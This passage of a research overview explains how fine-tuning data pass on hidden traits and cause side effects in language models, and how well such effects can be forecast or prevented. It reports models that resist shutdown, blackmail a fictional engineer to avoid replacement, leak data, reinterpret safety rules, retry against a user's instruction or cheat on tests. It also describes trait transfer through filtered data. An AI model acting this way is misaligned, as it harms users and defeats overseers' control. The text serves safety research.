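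The student was trained without digits, labels or the teacher's digit outputs, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. This is possible because the spare outputs and the digit outputs depend on the same earlier layers. Training the student to match the teacher's spare outputs changes those layers, and some of the changes also help it recognise digits.

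Kitkana and Arora measured how closely each training step matched the direction that would most improve digit recognition. The match was positive on 78% of steps but very weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the matching part of every step, the student learned the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The weak match therefore accounted for nearly all of the transfer. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), a trait grows over a long run if the steps' consistent pushes towards it add up to more than everything else that affects it.

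Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested the effect of sharing the teacher's starting weights in a similar network. Students that shared them reached 75%, compared with 9.5% for students that started with different weights. Training only the earlier layers gave 73%, while training only the weights of the spare outputs gave 8%.

Spare outputs and unlimited noise make transfer easy. Zhang and Chen tested a harder case, with networks that classified both digits and clothing. They trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained the student to match only the teacher's digit outputs, on pictures of digits. In a small, simple network, the student made the confusion about 41% as often as the teacher. In convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, the confusion barely transferred.

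### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain such effects by a regularity in how language models assign probabilities. Let s be a standing instruction such as "You really love owls", p a prompt and r a reply. They propose that one can describe the instruction by a vector φ(s) and the prompt and reply together by a vector ψ(p, r), such that

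log P(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩.

The brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Vectors with about 10,000 entries reproduce much of the pattern in real models' probabilities. In this approximation, adding an instruction changes the log-probability of every reply by the product of that reply's vector with one fixed direction, φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ means no instruction. Almost every reply correlates slightly with that direction, positively or negatively, even if it has nothing to do with owls.

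A teacher's replies tend to correlate positively with its instruction, since the instruction helped to produce them. Suppose each of 10,000 number lists is 1% more probable with the instruction than without it. Nobody could detect this from one list, but the whole set is about 10⁴³ times more probable (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to produce the whole set, and one way to do that is to make the student behave as if it had the instruction.

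This account predicts that ordinary data can have hidden effects too. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an existing dataset of preferences between pairs of answers and selected the pairs for which an instruction would most strengthen a model's preference for the better-rated answer. They left out pairs directly related to the instruction. Depending on the instruction, models trained on the selected pairs came to favour an animal, replied in a language that did not appear in the data, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. The pairs also had such effects on models from different families than the model used to select them.

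### One direction in the activations

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" changes a model's internal activity on average, compared with a neutral instruction. They then measured how fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers changes the student's internal activity. The directions of the two changes became more closely aligned as training went on, while a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers showed little alignment.

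Interventions on both models suggest that this direction carries most of the trait. When the researchers removed it while the teacher was writing numbers, the numbers passed on almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had the instruction. When they added the direction to a model without the instruction, that model's numbers did pass on the trait. In the student, undoing the change along its learned direction removed more than half of the effect. Blank and colleagues do not claim that one direction explains the whole effect.

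Their account also explains why some traits fail to spread. For 16 animals, they measured how well a direction could make the original model prefer the animal and how well the preference spread to students through numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correlation between the two was 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction did not change the model's stated preference, and students did not acquire the preference. Students can also learn a random direction from a teacher's outputs, but they show no new preference because the direction corresponds to no trait.

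A direction for cats makes a model talk about cats and also slightly changes its unrelated outputs, in ways that depend on the details of that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats from the data but leaves the slight changes. A student based on the same model can reproduce those changes by learning the direction, which also gives it the liking for cats. In another model, the corresponding direction has different side effects. Adding Qwen's direction to Qwen made it better at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the trait, but adding OLMo's direction to OLMo made it worse at predicting those numbers.

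Both accounts therefore treat a trait as a direction with which many examples align slightly, and fine-tuning as adding up these small effects. They differ on how much of this is shared between models. Aden-Ali's group assumes that different models represent a prompt and reply in roughly the same way, so their selected pairs should work across models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that classical subliminal learning does not transfer between different models in this way. A plausible reason is that different models represent English answers similarly because the answers have a meaning, whereas arbitrary numbers mostly reflect the quirks of the model that wrote them. If so, the shared-model condition applies to data like the number lists, but not to hidden effects in general.

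Alex Cloud told Brodsky, in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, that because of this condition, developers need to worry about the effect in only a limited number of settings. But one of those settings is common, because companies often train models on the outputs of their own earlier models. Aden-Ali's results add another case, in which no teacher with the trait wrote the data.

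### What a dataset specifies

Student models trained on number lists from a teacher model that prefers owls develop different preferences from those trained on a neutral teacher's lists, even though a person comparing the lists would have no reason to choose one set over the other. The sets differ in how often some numbers follow others, and the training algorithm responds to those frequencies. A specification made of examples includes all such regularities as well as the content a person sees.

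OpenAI could find the goblins in its fine-tuning data by searching for the word, but number lists contain no word that names the trait. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, say that the data strengthen tendencies the student model already had, and that the models are not encrypting a message.

The effect of a dataset also depends on which model is trained on it. The same lists of numbers affected GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Even GPT-4.1 nano could have fit the lists without coming to like owls, by changing only how it writes numbers, just as a model could learn to use old names only for birds.

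### How often the effect fails

Li, Ying and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91% of replies, compared with 3% for a student of a neutral teacher. When the teacher answered medical questions instead of continuing number lists, the rate in a similar test was 34%.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* how easily the effect disappears. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. The original Qwen2.5 model named wolves in 9% of replies. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them in 21% of replies at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any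 rank they tried, and no preference transferred in Llama 3.1. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect vanished.

The effect also depended on the standing instructions. The student that named wolves in 50% of replies did so in only 13% when the researchers removed the sentence telling it that it was Qwen. Another student, trained and tested with a sentence that called it ChatGPT, named wolves 98% of the time, but less than 1% of the time when the sentence called it Qwen. These scores are somewhat rough, because the researchers counted only replies that contained the exact word, and students of teachers that favoured wolves often named the wolverine instead.

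The word "artifact" now looks too strong. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the trait spreads at every rank with enough data and a step size adjusted to the rank. It also spreads when all the weights are trained, though this took far more examples, up to a million. Variety mattered more than repetition, and at high ranks two passes through 25,800 examples worked better than 40 passes through 10,000. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, so a small set of a teacher's outputs is less likely to pass on a trait.

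Transfer also depends on the optimiser. In language models, Blank and colleagues found it only with methods that adjust the step size separately for each parameter, not with plain gradient descent. They mention other researchers who did find transfer with plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result. According to Nature Asia, the original team acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits, and that how more complex ones might spread needs further research.

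When a trait seems not to have been passed on, the test may sometimes have failed to detect it. In one run described in the LessWrong post, the student almost never answered "cat" during the first thousand training steps, although the probability it assigned to that word rose smoothly from the start. The usual way of generating replies leaves out very improbable words, so a test that only counted answers would have missed the change.

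## How well people and models predict the results of training

Most of the explanations for surprising behaviour came after the behaviour. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward after they had spread, and the researchers who trained a model on old bird names worked out afterwards why it might answer like someone from the nineteenth century. Such explanations may well be right, but giving one is not the same as having predicted the result, because it is easy to find an explanation for almost any result. If the model had used old names for birds and changed in no other way, someone could just as easily have said that 208 examples on one subject are too few to affect its answers on others.

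A prediction must be made before the result and rule out some outcomes. The readers' forecasts about the maze-solving mouse met both conditions. Fewer such predictions have been recorded for the side effects of fine-tuning.

### Who expected emergent misalignment?

Betley and colleagues write in the supplement to their *Nature* paper that, to the best of their knowledge, "no one has predicted this type of behavior before". Owain Evans, a member of the team, says in an interview with Qureshi that he also knows of no theory or conceptual argument that implied the result (80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, transcript).

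Before publishing, the team described the experiment to some people and asked them to predict the outcome, without mentioning that it had been surprising. Evans says the respondents in this "little survey" did not expect the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, describes the respondents as experts who found the result highly unexpected. The survey seems to have been informal, but the respondents did not yet know the result, so hindsight cannot have influenced their predictions.

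*Nature*'s reviewers knew the results of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* but disagreed about how surprising they were, according to the published peer review file. The first referee found it "very surprising" that training on insecure code would make a model hostile to humans, since the two seem very different. The second initially called the observation novel, but wrote in the next round that it was not surprising. Earlier research had found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so the referee reasoned that a narrow dataset could weaken refusals in general.

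Someone forecasting from this argument would have expected a model trained on insecure code to start helping with harmful requests. The model usually still refused such requests, but it gave malicious answers to innocent questions. Betley's team made much the same point in reply. The referee also suggested that the model had inferred a hidden objective from the code and applied it elsewhere, as in goal misgeneralisation. This is closer to what happened, but more than one objective fits the code, and the suggestion gives no way to tell which one to expect.

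The size of the result also affects how surprising it is. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* argues that the largest figures in the original study came from hand-picked test questions or from asking for answers in a code-like format, and that the rates in a cleaner test were hardly notable. The commenter concedes that even a rate of about 5% could be surprising, because the test questions have so little to do with code. A survey can settle this only if respondents predict a rate, not just whether a model will become misaligned.

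### Twenty-one researchers and 64 datasets

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, ran a larger test of advance prediction. They used 6,575 small datasets produced by automated search. Training on each one makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or speaking as if in the nineteenth century.

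Many of the datasets look ordinary. One contains 150 everyday questions with sensible answers, on subjects such as houseplants, lazy colleagues and a trip to Japan. After training on it, a small model sometimes gave flustered replies when users insulted it, including one that contained "I'm sorry" six times. The effect was weak, as is often the case in this collection, and only 11 of 80 test replies showed any sign of it.

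Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning researchers, most of them at PhD level. Each participant read nine datasets, with ten examples visible at first and the rest available on request. After at least 45 seconds, the eight behaviours appeared as options, and the participant chose the one they expected training on the data to cause. One of the nine datasets was an attention check whose examples openly showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who failed this check, which left 21 participants and 168 predictions about 64 datasets.

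The researchers originally planned to accept only the target, the behaviour that the search had aimed for, as a correct answer. By this count the participants were right 20.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. After the study, the researchers found that many datasets had several side effects, so they trained the small model on each dataset twice more, tested it for all eight behaviours, and also accepted any behaviour that appeared both times. All 64 datasets caused at least one behaviour besides their target. Under the new rule the participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 49.6% for random guessing, which rose because about half of the options now counted as correct.

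The participants' lead over chance was therefore 8.3 percentage points by the first count and 12.9 by the second, with 95% intervals about 14 points wide. They probably did better than guessing, though not by much. They also seem to have known how limited their predictions were, since most described their answers as educated guesses and their accuracy rose with their stated confidence. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction and looked beyond the first ten examples in 35% of cases, so studying the data for longer might have helped.

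### What the model's 86% measures

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made three predictions for each of the same datasets. It was right 57% of the time by the first count and 86% by the second.

Much of the difference between these two figures comes from one answer, "resisting shutdown". Of the model's 192 predictions, 82 did not name the target, and 64 of those 82 were "resisting shutdown". This behaviour appeared after training on 43 of the 64 datasets, and 44 of the 64 predictions of it counted as correct (69%), about what one would expect if the model had not read the data. Someone who chose "resisting shutdown" for every dataset would have scored 67%, more than the human researchers, but only 12.5% by the stricter count.

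Ye and colleagues think this behaviour is so common because the original model often answers questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a standard refusal, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to engage with them. Knowing this is useful to a developer, and forecasters rightly get credit for it in the second count, but the first count better measures how much they can tell from a particular dataset. On that count, the model's lead over people is even larger, at 57% against 20.8%. Larger language models were not consistently better than smaller ones at the task.

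Choosing from eight options is also easier than a developer's task, since nobody gives the developer a list of possible side effects. In a separate test on the whole collection, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and named four possible side effects without a list to choose from. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the target even loosely.

Some effects of training do not recur, so even someone who understood the data perfectly could not predict every run. Ye and colleagues repeated the training on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, and only 66% of the datasets produced their target behaviour again by the strict criterion. Most of the datasets that failed had produced only a weak effect the first time.

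### Predicting what will change

Before fine-tuning a model, a developer might want to know whether its behaviour will change outside the subject of the data, what will change, on which inputs, and by how much. For the datasets in Ye's collection, behaviour usually does change outside the subject of the data. Among the retrained models that produced their target behaviour again, 96% also showed at least one of the 17 other behaviours that Ye and colleagues tested for, and they showed four others on average. Predicting only that something will change is therefore fairly safe but not very helpful.

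Predicting what will change is harder, and the wording of the developers' intentions is a poor guide. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time and by two methods, and then measured how closely each trained model followed all 66. The test scenarios required a choice between two actions, each favoured by a different value. They expressed each effect as a fraction of the largest possible change in that direction. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 counts as 0.25, because it covers a quarter of the distance to 1, and a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 counts as −0.25, because it covers a quarter of the distance to 0.

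Descriptions of values were almost useless for predicting how training on one value would affect others. Similarity of description had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects. Liu and colleagues made much better predictions by measuring the model's internal activity before training. For each value, they calculated the average difference in activity between replies that support the value and replies that oppose it. They treated two values as similar if these differences pointed in similar directions, and this similarity had a correlation of 0.45 with the effects of training.

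Comparing the text of the same replies gave better forecasts than the descriptions but worse ones than the model's internal activity. Examples of a value in practice are therefore more informative than its definition. A correlation of 0.45 still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of the effects. No measure of similarity could have reached a correlation above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

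Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 traits, such as power-seeking and cooperation, fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of each trait, and measured the effects on all the others. Training had some unwelcome effects. For example, training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training for ethics based on duties and rules strengthened their tendency towards self-preservation.

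The forecasts had the following rank correlations with the effects of fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Effects of the same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| Effects of instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given a description of the experiment | about 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself | 0.23 |

The best forecast came from a trial run on another model. Ye and colleagues similarly found that 72% of their datasets caused the target behaviour in all five of the other models they tried. A company can therefore learn a good deal about what a dataset will do to a large model by first training a small one on it. Instructing the model to show the trait takes even less compute and works nearly as well, but the developer has to know which trait the data will produce, and this is often the hard part.

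Claude's forecasts also test the explanations that researchers have proposed. In some conditions, Hunter and colleagues told Claude to reason from a particular theory, such as the idea that traits go together in models as they do in people. None of these theories clearly improved on Claude's own judgement. They may still be correct, but so far they are more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. At best, Claude predicted the direction of the effect correctly 64% of the time, and the models' predictions about themselves were right 60% of the time.

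Another method that takes little compute is to put some training examples in the prompt and see how the model's answers to other questions change. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, this worked well for a base model, with a correlation of 0.67, but poorly for the assistant version of the same model, at 0.16. It would also have failed to predict emergent misalignment, which did not appear when Betley's team put the insecure code in the prompt instead of training on it.

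Specialised models can also be trained to forecast the results of fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues cite *Alignment Forecasting*, a September 2026 report by Chen and colleagues, as an example. One way is to show a model some examples from a dataset and an unrelated question, and train it to give the answer it would give after fine-tuning on that dataset. Developers need many completed fine-tuning runs to supply the correct answers, but they can then reuse the forecaster on new datasets. In early experiments this worked for a model with 4 billion parameters, but not for one with 0.5 billion. The cases were fairly easy, such as training on bad career advice leading to bad financial advice, so the experiments do not yet show that a trained forecaster can succeed where people fail.

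Researchers have done less work on predicting which inputs a change will affect. The best candidate predictor is the distance between the model's internal representations of a prompt and of the training data. This distance roughly predicts which prompts will get misaligned answers, but not whether training will cause such answers in the first place.

### Predicting how large the change will be

The size of a side effect is the hardest thing to forecast without training a model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast it with a method that resembles steering. They ran the training examples through the original model and averaged its internal activity at the end of each example. They then added this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the activity of every layer while the model answered a test question. If the altered model mentioned pandas more often,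 for example, they predicted that training on the data would have the same effect. In one comparison, the method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets designed to instil a preference without mentioning it. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in them. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's replies that named the preferred item.

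| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but missed nearly all of the increase, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method forecast that 23.2% of replies would name pandas, but 63.4% did after training.

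Even these figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. The forecast depends on the strength α, and Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who has not yet trained the model has no obvious way to choose α. With samples of the Reagan data, a strength of 2 gave forecasts of around 20%, while a strength of 3 gave between 0% and 12% because the model began to produce nonsense.

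The method was no better at ranking datasets by risk. Wang and colleagues also used it to predict how often a model would give unsafe replies after training on four other datasets, two of general instructions and two of code. It correctly predicted an increase for all four, but the two datasets with the highest predicted rates had the smallest increases.

Forecasts of size become much better once some models have been trained. In experiments by Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, five models learned to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, or to flatter users excessively. The researchers varied the amount of data, the step size and other settings, and compared how often each model showed the behaviour on the training subject with how often it did so on others. If p is the first rate and q the second, the results lay close to the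 line

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ c + mΦ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If c is −0.5 and m is 0.8 for training on medicine and testing on home repairs, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time should give unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the repair rate should rise to about 62%.

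Each pair of subjects has its own line, which is mostly the same across models. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line without one of the models and used it to predict that model's results. For the typical pair, the line accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in flattery. In one exception, when models trained on advice about extreme sports answered medical questions, the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. The line can also change if training updates only some of a model's layers.

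This is the most successful forecast of size, but it is narrower than the others. The developer has to know which behaviour to look for, have results from several models trained on the same subject, and have trained the new model far enough to measure p. The developer can then use the line instead of testing that model on every other subject, but still has to train it.

### Were the hard cases chosen because they are hard?

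A sceptic can object that these studies provide little evidence about ordinary training. Ye's search favoured datasets whose effects language models failed to predict, and the well-known cases became well known because they were surprising. A score of 63% on such material reflects its difficulty and does not measure how predictable ordinary training is, just as the share of real faults among prompts selected by a search does not measure the rate of faults in everyday use.

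The objection is correct, and it applies to the model's score as well as the people's. Ye and colleagues chose the 64 datasets by how many of three GPT-5.6 models had named the target, with 16 datasets each for none, one, two and three. This fixes the three models' average accuracy at 50%, and their individual scores were 44%, 45% and 61%. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three, so its 57% in the main comparison partly reflects this selection.

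The participants also did better on easier material. On the attention check, where the examples openly showed the behaviour, 21 of the 25 participants chose correctly. They scored 24 points above chance on datasets whose target all three models had found, but only 5 points above chance on datasets whose target none of the models had found. Most fine-tuning data are presumably more like the attention check, since a company that trains a model on customer service conversations usually gets a model that is better at customer service.

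But selection cannot be the whole explanation, because forecasts were also weak in studies that did not look for surprises. Hunter's team chose its 24 traits for their relevance to psychology and AI safety, and Liu's team took its values from a document that guides the training of a real assistant. Hunter's study may make side effects look less predictable than they are. The researchers removed test questions that overlapped with other traits, which took out some of the most obvious connections. They also did each training run only once, so chance differences between runs lowered every correlation. Still, the same training on other models gave a correlation of 0.71, so the results had a good deal of regularity that Claude did not foresee.

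Unforeseen side effects have also occurred in commercial development. According to Ye and colleagues, a dataset about business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, and this came to light after deployment. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had also trained internal models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to find out what they were capable of. The models became somewhat malicious, which nobody had intended.

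Two cases do not show how often training gives unexpected results, because companies have little reason to report the runs that went as expected. To estimate that rate, developers would have to choose ordinary datasets in advance, write down their forecasts, and then test each trained model for many behaviours besides those they had in mind. Such testing takes a lot of resources. Even with a small model (1.7 billion parameters), Ye and colleagues ran the full set of tests on only a sample of their collection.

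## What can be added when the specification is not enough

Developers who cannot reliably forecast the side effects of their data might still avoid them by specifying more. In the coloured shapes example, they could label a red circle, which adds a constraint that eliminates two of the four rules. Or they could make the network more sensitive to shape than to colour, which would leave all four rules possible but change which one training is likely to produce. This second change can affect inputs that nobody considered, for better or worse, while a new constraint reliably affects only inputs like those the developers thought to add.

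### Written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe in prose how the companies' models should behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) traces some of the differences between the documents to different views on whether to guide a model mainly by clear rules or by values and judgement that it can apply in context.

Gradient descent needs a loss or a reward, and a page of prose is neither. Developers therefore turn the text into training material, mainly in three forms:

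- **Example answers.** A model answers requests with the relevant passage in its prompt, and developers fine-tune on the answers with the passage removed. In OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, the examples include the model's written reasoning about the rules.
- **Rewards.** A second model reads the passage and scores answers by how well they comply with it.
- **Documents.** A language model writes articles and stories about the rules, and the model in training learns to predict them, as in pretraining.

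*SpecAlign* (2026) describes a way to use a long rulebook to generate preferences between answers. Several models work against one another to produce cases near the boundaries of the rules, since ordinary post-training data seldom cover such cases. Models trained on these preferences followed the rules better without becoming overcautious. Each case adds a constraint, but the rulebook also applies to cases that nobody wrote out, where the model might fail to do what the text requires.

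A model can state a rule correctly and still break it. A question about a rule and a situation where the rule applies are different inputs, and a model can learn the right output for one without learning it for the other. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in models trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution. It reports that models with better recall of the constitution also behaved better in tests, so the training had done more than teach them to recite it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

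A model may also know a rule and misapply it. Li and colleagues tested models in a fictional scenario where the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Some models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify the harmful action. The researchers compared three rulebooks with the same five core rules. One stated the rules without explanation, another explained the values behind them, and the third replaced the explanations with detailed subrules of the same length. In a Qwen2.5 model, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Both longer rulebooks also reduced harmful behaviour overall.

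In other cases, a competing aim in the same prompt outweighs the rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes rare cases in which a user had told the model not to retry failed requests. The model recognised in its reasoning that the user had anticipated these failures, but retried anyway for the sake of "the overriding GOAL stated at top". Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic will report in its system cards where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions.

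Developers can also put a rule in the standing instructions, as OpenAI did with goblins. This changes the model's input but not the learned function, so the old behaviour may return when someone uses the model without the instruction.

### Broader examples

Kutasov and colleagues give a detailed account of repairing a fault with more data. In an earlier set of tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all the training meant to make the models harmless had used ordinary chat, but in the tests the model used tools and acted on its own.

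Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant always declined to do harm. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers also reasoned about the ethics of the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader set of held-out tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on near-copies of the test constrained the model's behaviour in similar situations, but made the test less useful for finding the same fault elsewhere.

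A less similar dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, did better. The assistant in these conversations has no opportunity to do harm itself. With 3 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), this dataset matched the result of about 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model also did better on the broader tests. The quality of the answers mattered too. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

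The advice data contain no cases like the test, so they must have changed the model's behaviour there by changing how it generalised, presumably by favouring a rule about ethical conduct over one about a particular kind of scenario. Adding variety had a similar but smaller effect. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to chat-based reinforcement learning, misbehaviour in the tests fell faster during training, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks.

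### Documents before fine-tuning

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that developers can change which rule a model learns without changing the fine-tuning data. Their fine-tuning examples express preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences are consistent with caring about affordable food, favouring things associated with America, or just liking certain cheeses.

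Researchers trained two copies of a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same examples of cheese preferences. One set of documents explained those preferences by affordability and the other by American values. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

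This is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training. Li and colleagues also tried it on the email scenario, using documents about why a model should not put its own survival first. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without midtraining, fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. But with enough of those examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so midtraining may help less when later training is extensive.

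OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test with much more training after the documents. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and made three versions:

1. One learned from 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose the right action.
2. One learned from 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose the wrong action.
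3. One skipped this stage.

Each set of documents contained about 340 million tokens and included invented news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and film summaries. All three versions then went through the same post-training in mathematics, programming and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.

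The effect carried over to multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems like those in the documents. The version trained on good behaviour chose the right action most often, followed by the version without documents and then the one trained on bad behaviour. The differences were smaller on textbook questions, which were slightly less like the documents.

In chat tests, the version trained on documents describing good behaviour and the version trained on documents describing bad behaviour acted similarly on five of seven measures. The first did better in a blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on every measure as the version trained without these documents. OpenAI suggests that the subject of the documents may have mattered more than the conduct they described, since both sets made AI safety more prominent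 to the model. In tests where the model acted with tools, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning.

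The two results are compatible because the experiments differ. Anthropic's documents describe the character the model will later play, whereas OpenAI's describe various fictional systems. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it could build on what the model had learned from the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. Nobody has tested these differences separately. OpenAI adds that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that a different kind of document might work better.

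### Accounting for the unwanted behaviour

Some datasets teach a useful skill together with an unwanted habit. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose adding an instruction that asks for the habit to the training prompts, and leaving it out when people use the model. In their simplest example, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both traits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English and still often used capitals.

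The researchers also mixed equal numbers of Spanish and French answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the instruction to the Spanish examples only, the model never answered in Spanish.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The arithmetic of the loss shows why this is plausible. Let p be the probability that the model chooses Spanish and s the score it gives Spanish before it converts scores to probabilities. For a Spanish example,

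ℓ = −log p and ∂ℓ/∂s = p − 1.

If p is 0.001 without the instruction, the slope is −0.999, and training pushes the score up strongly. If the instruction raises p to 0.98, the slope is −0.02, about a fiftieth as large. The capitals remain unlikely even with the instruction, so the model still learns them.

The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still wrote insecure code after the instruction was removed, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained without it. Tan and colleagues think this also explains why training on insecure code that users requested for teaching caused so little misalignment in the original experiment, since the request explains the flaws.

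A separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to programs that cheat on tests and to shortcuts. In one experiment, a model was trained to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience was favourable and every other review was not. Instructing the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience prevented most of the loss of accuracy that the shortcut would have caused. The developers had to know about the shortcut to write this instruction. Small changes of wording can also affect how well the method works. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with mistakes later, but "respond as if" worked much less well.

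Inoculation makes a different rule easy to learn, "speak Spanish when told to", which the model already follows. It does this without changing the example answers or adding new cases. It even removes a constraint if every training prompt contains the instruction, because the data then include no examples of what the model should do without it.

### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether three common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only confine it to certain contexts. The remedies were inoculation, mixing bad examples with harmless ones, and fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards. All three worked on the usual test questions. The researchers then changed the prompts to resemble the training data, for instance by asking the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code.

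| Training | Misbehaviour measured | Ordinary prompt | Prompt resembling training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Misaligned answers | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
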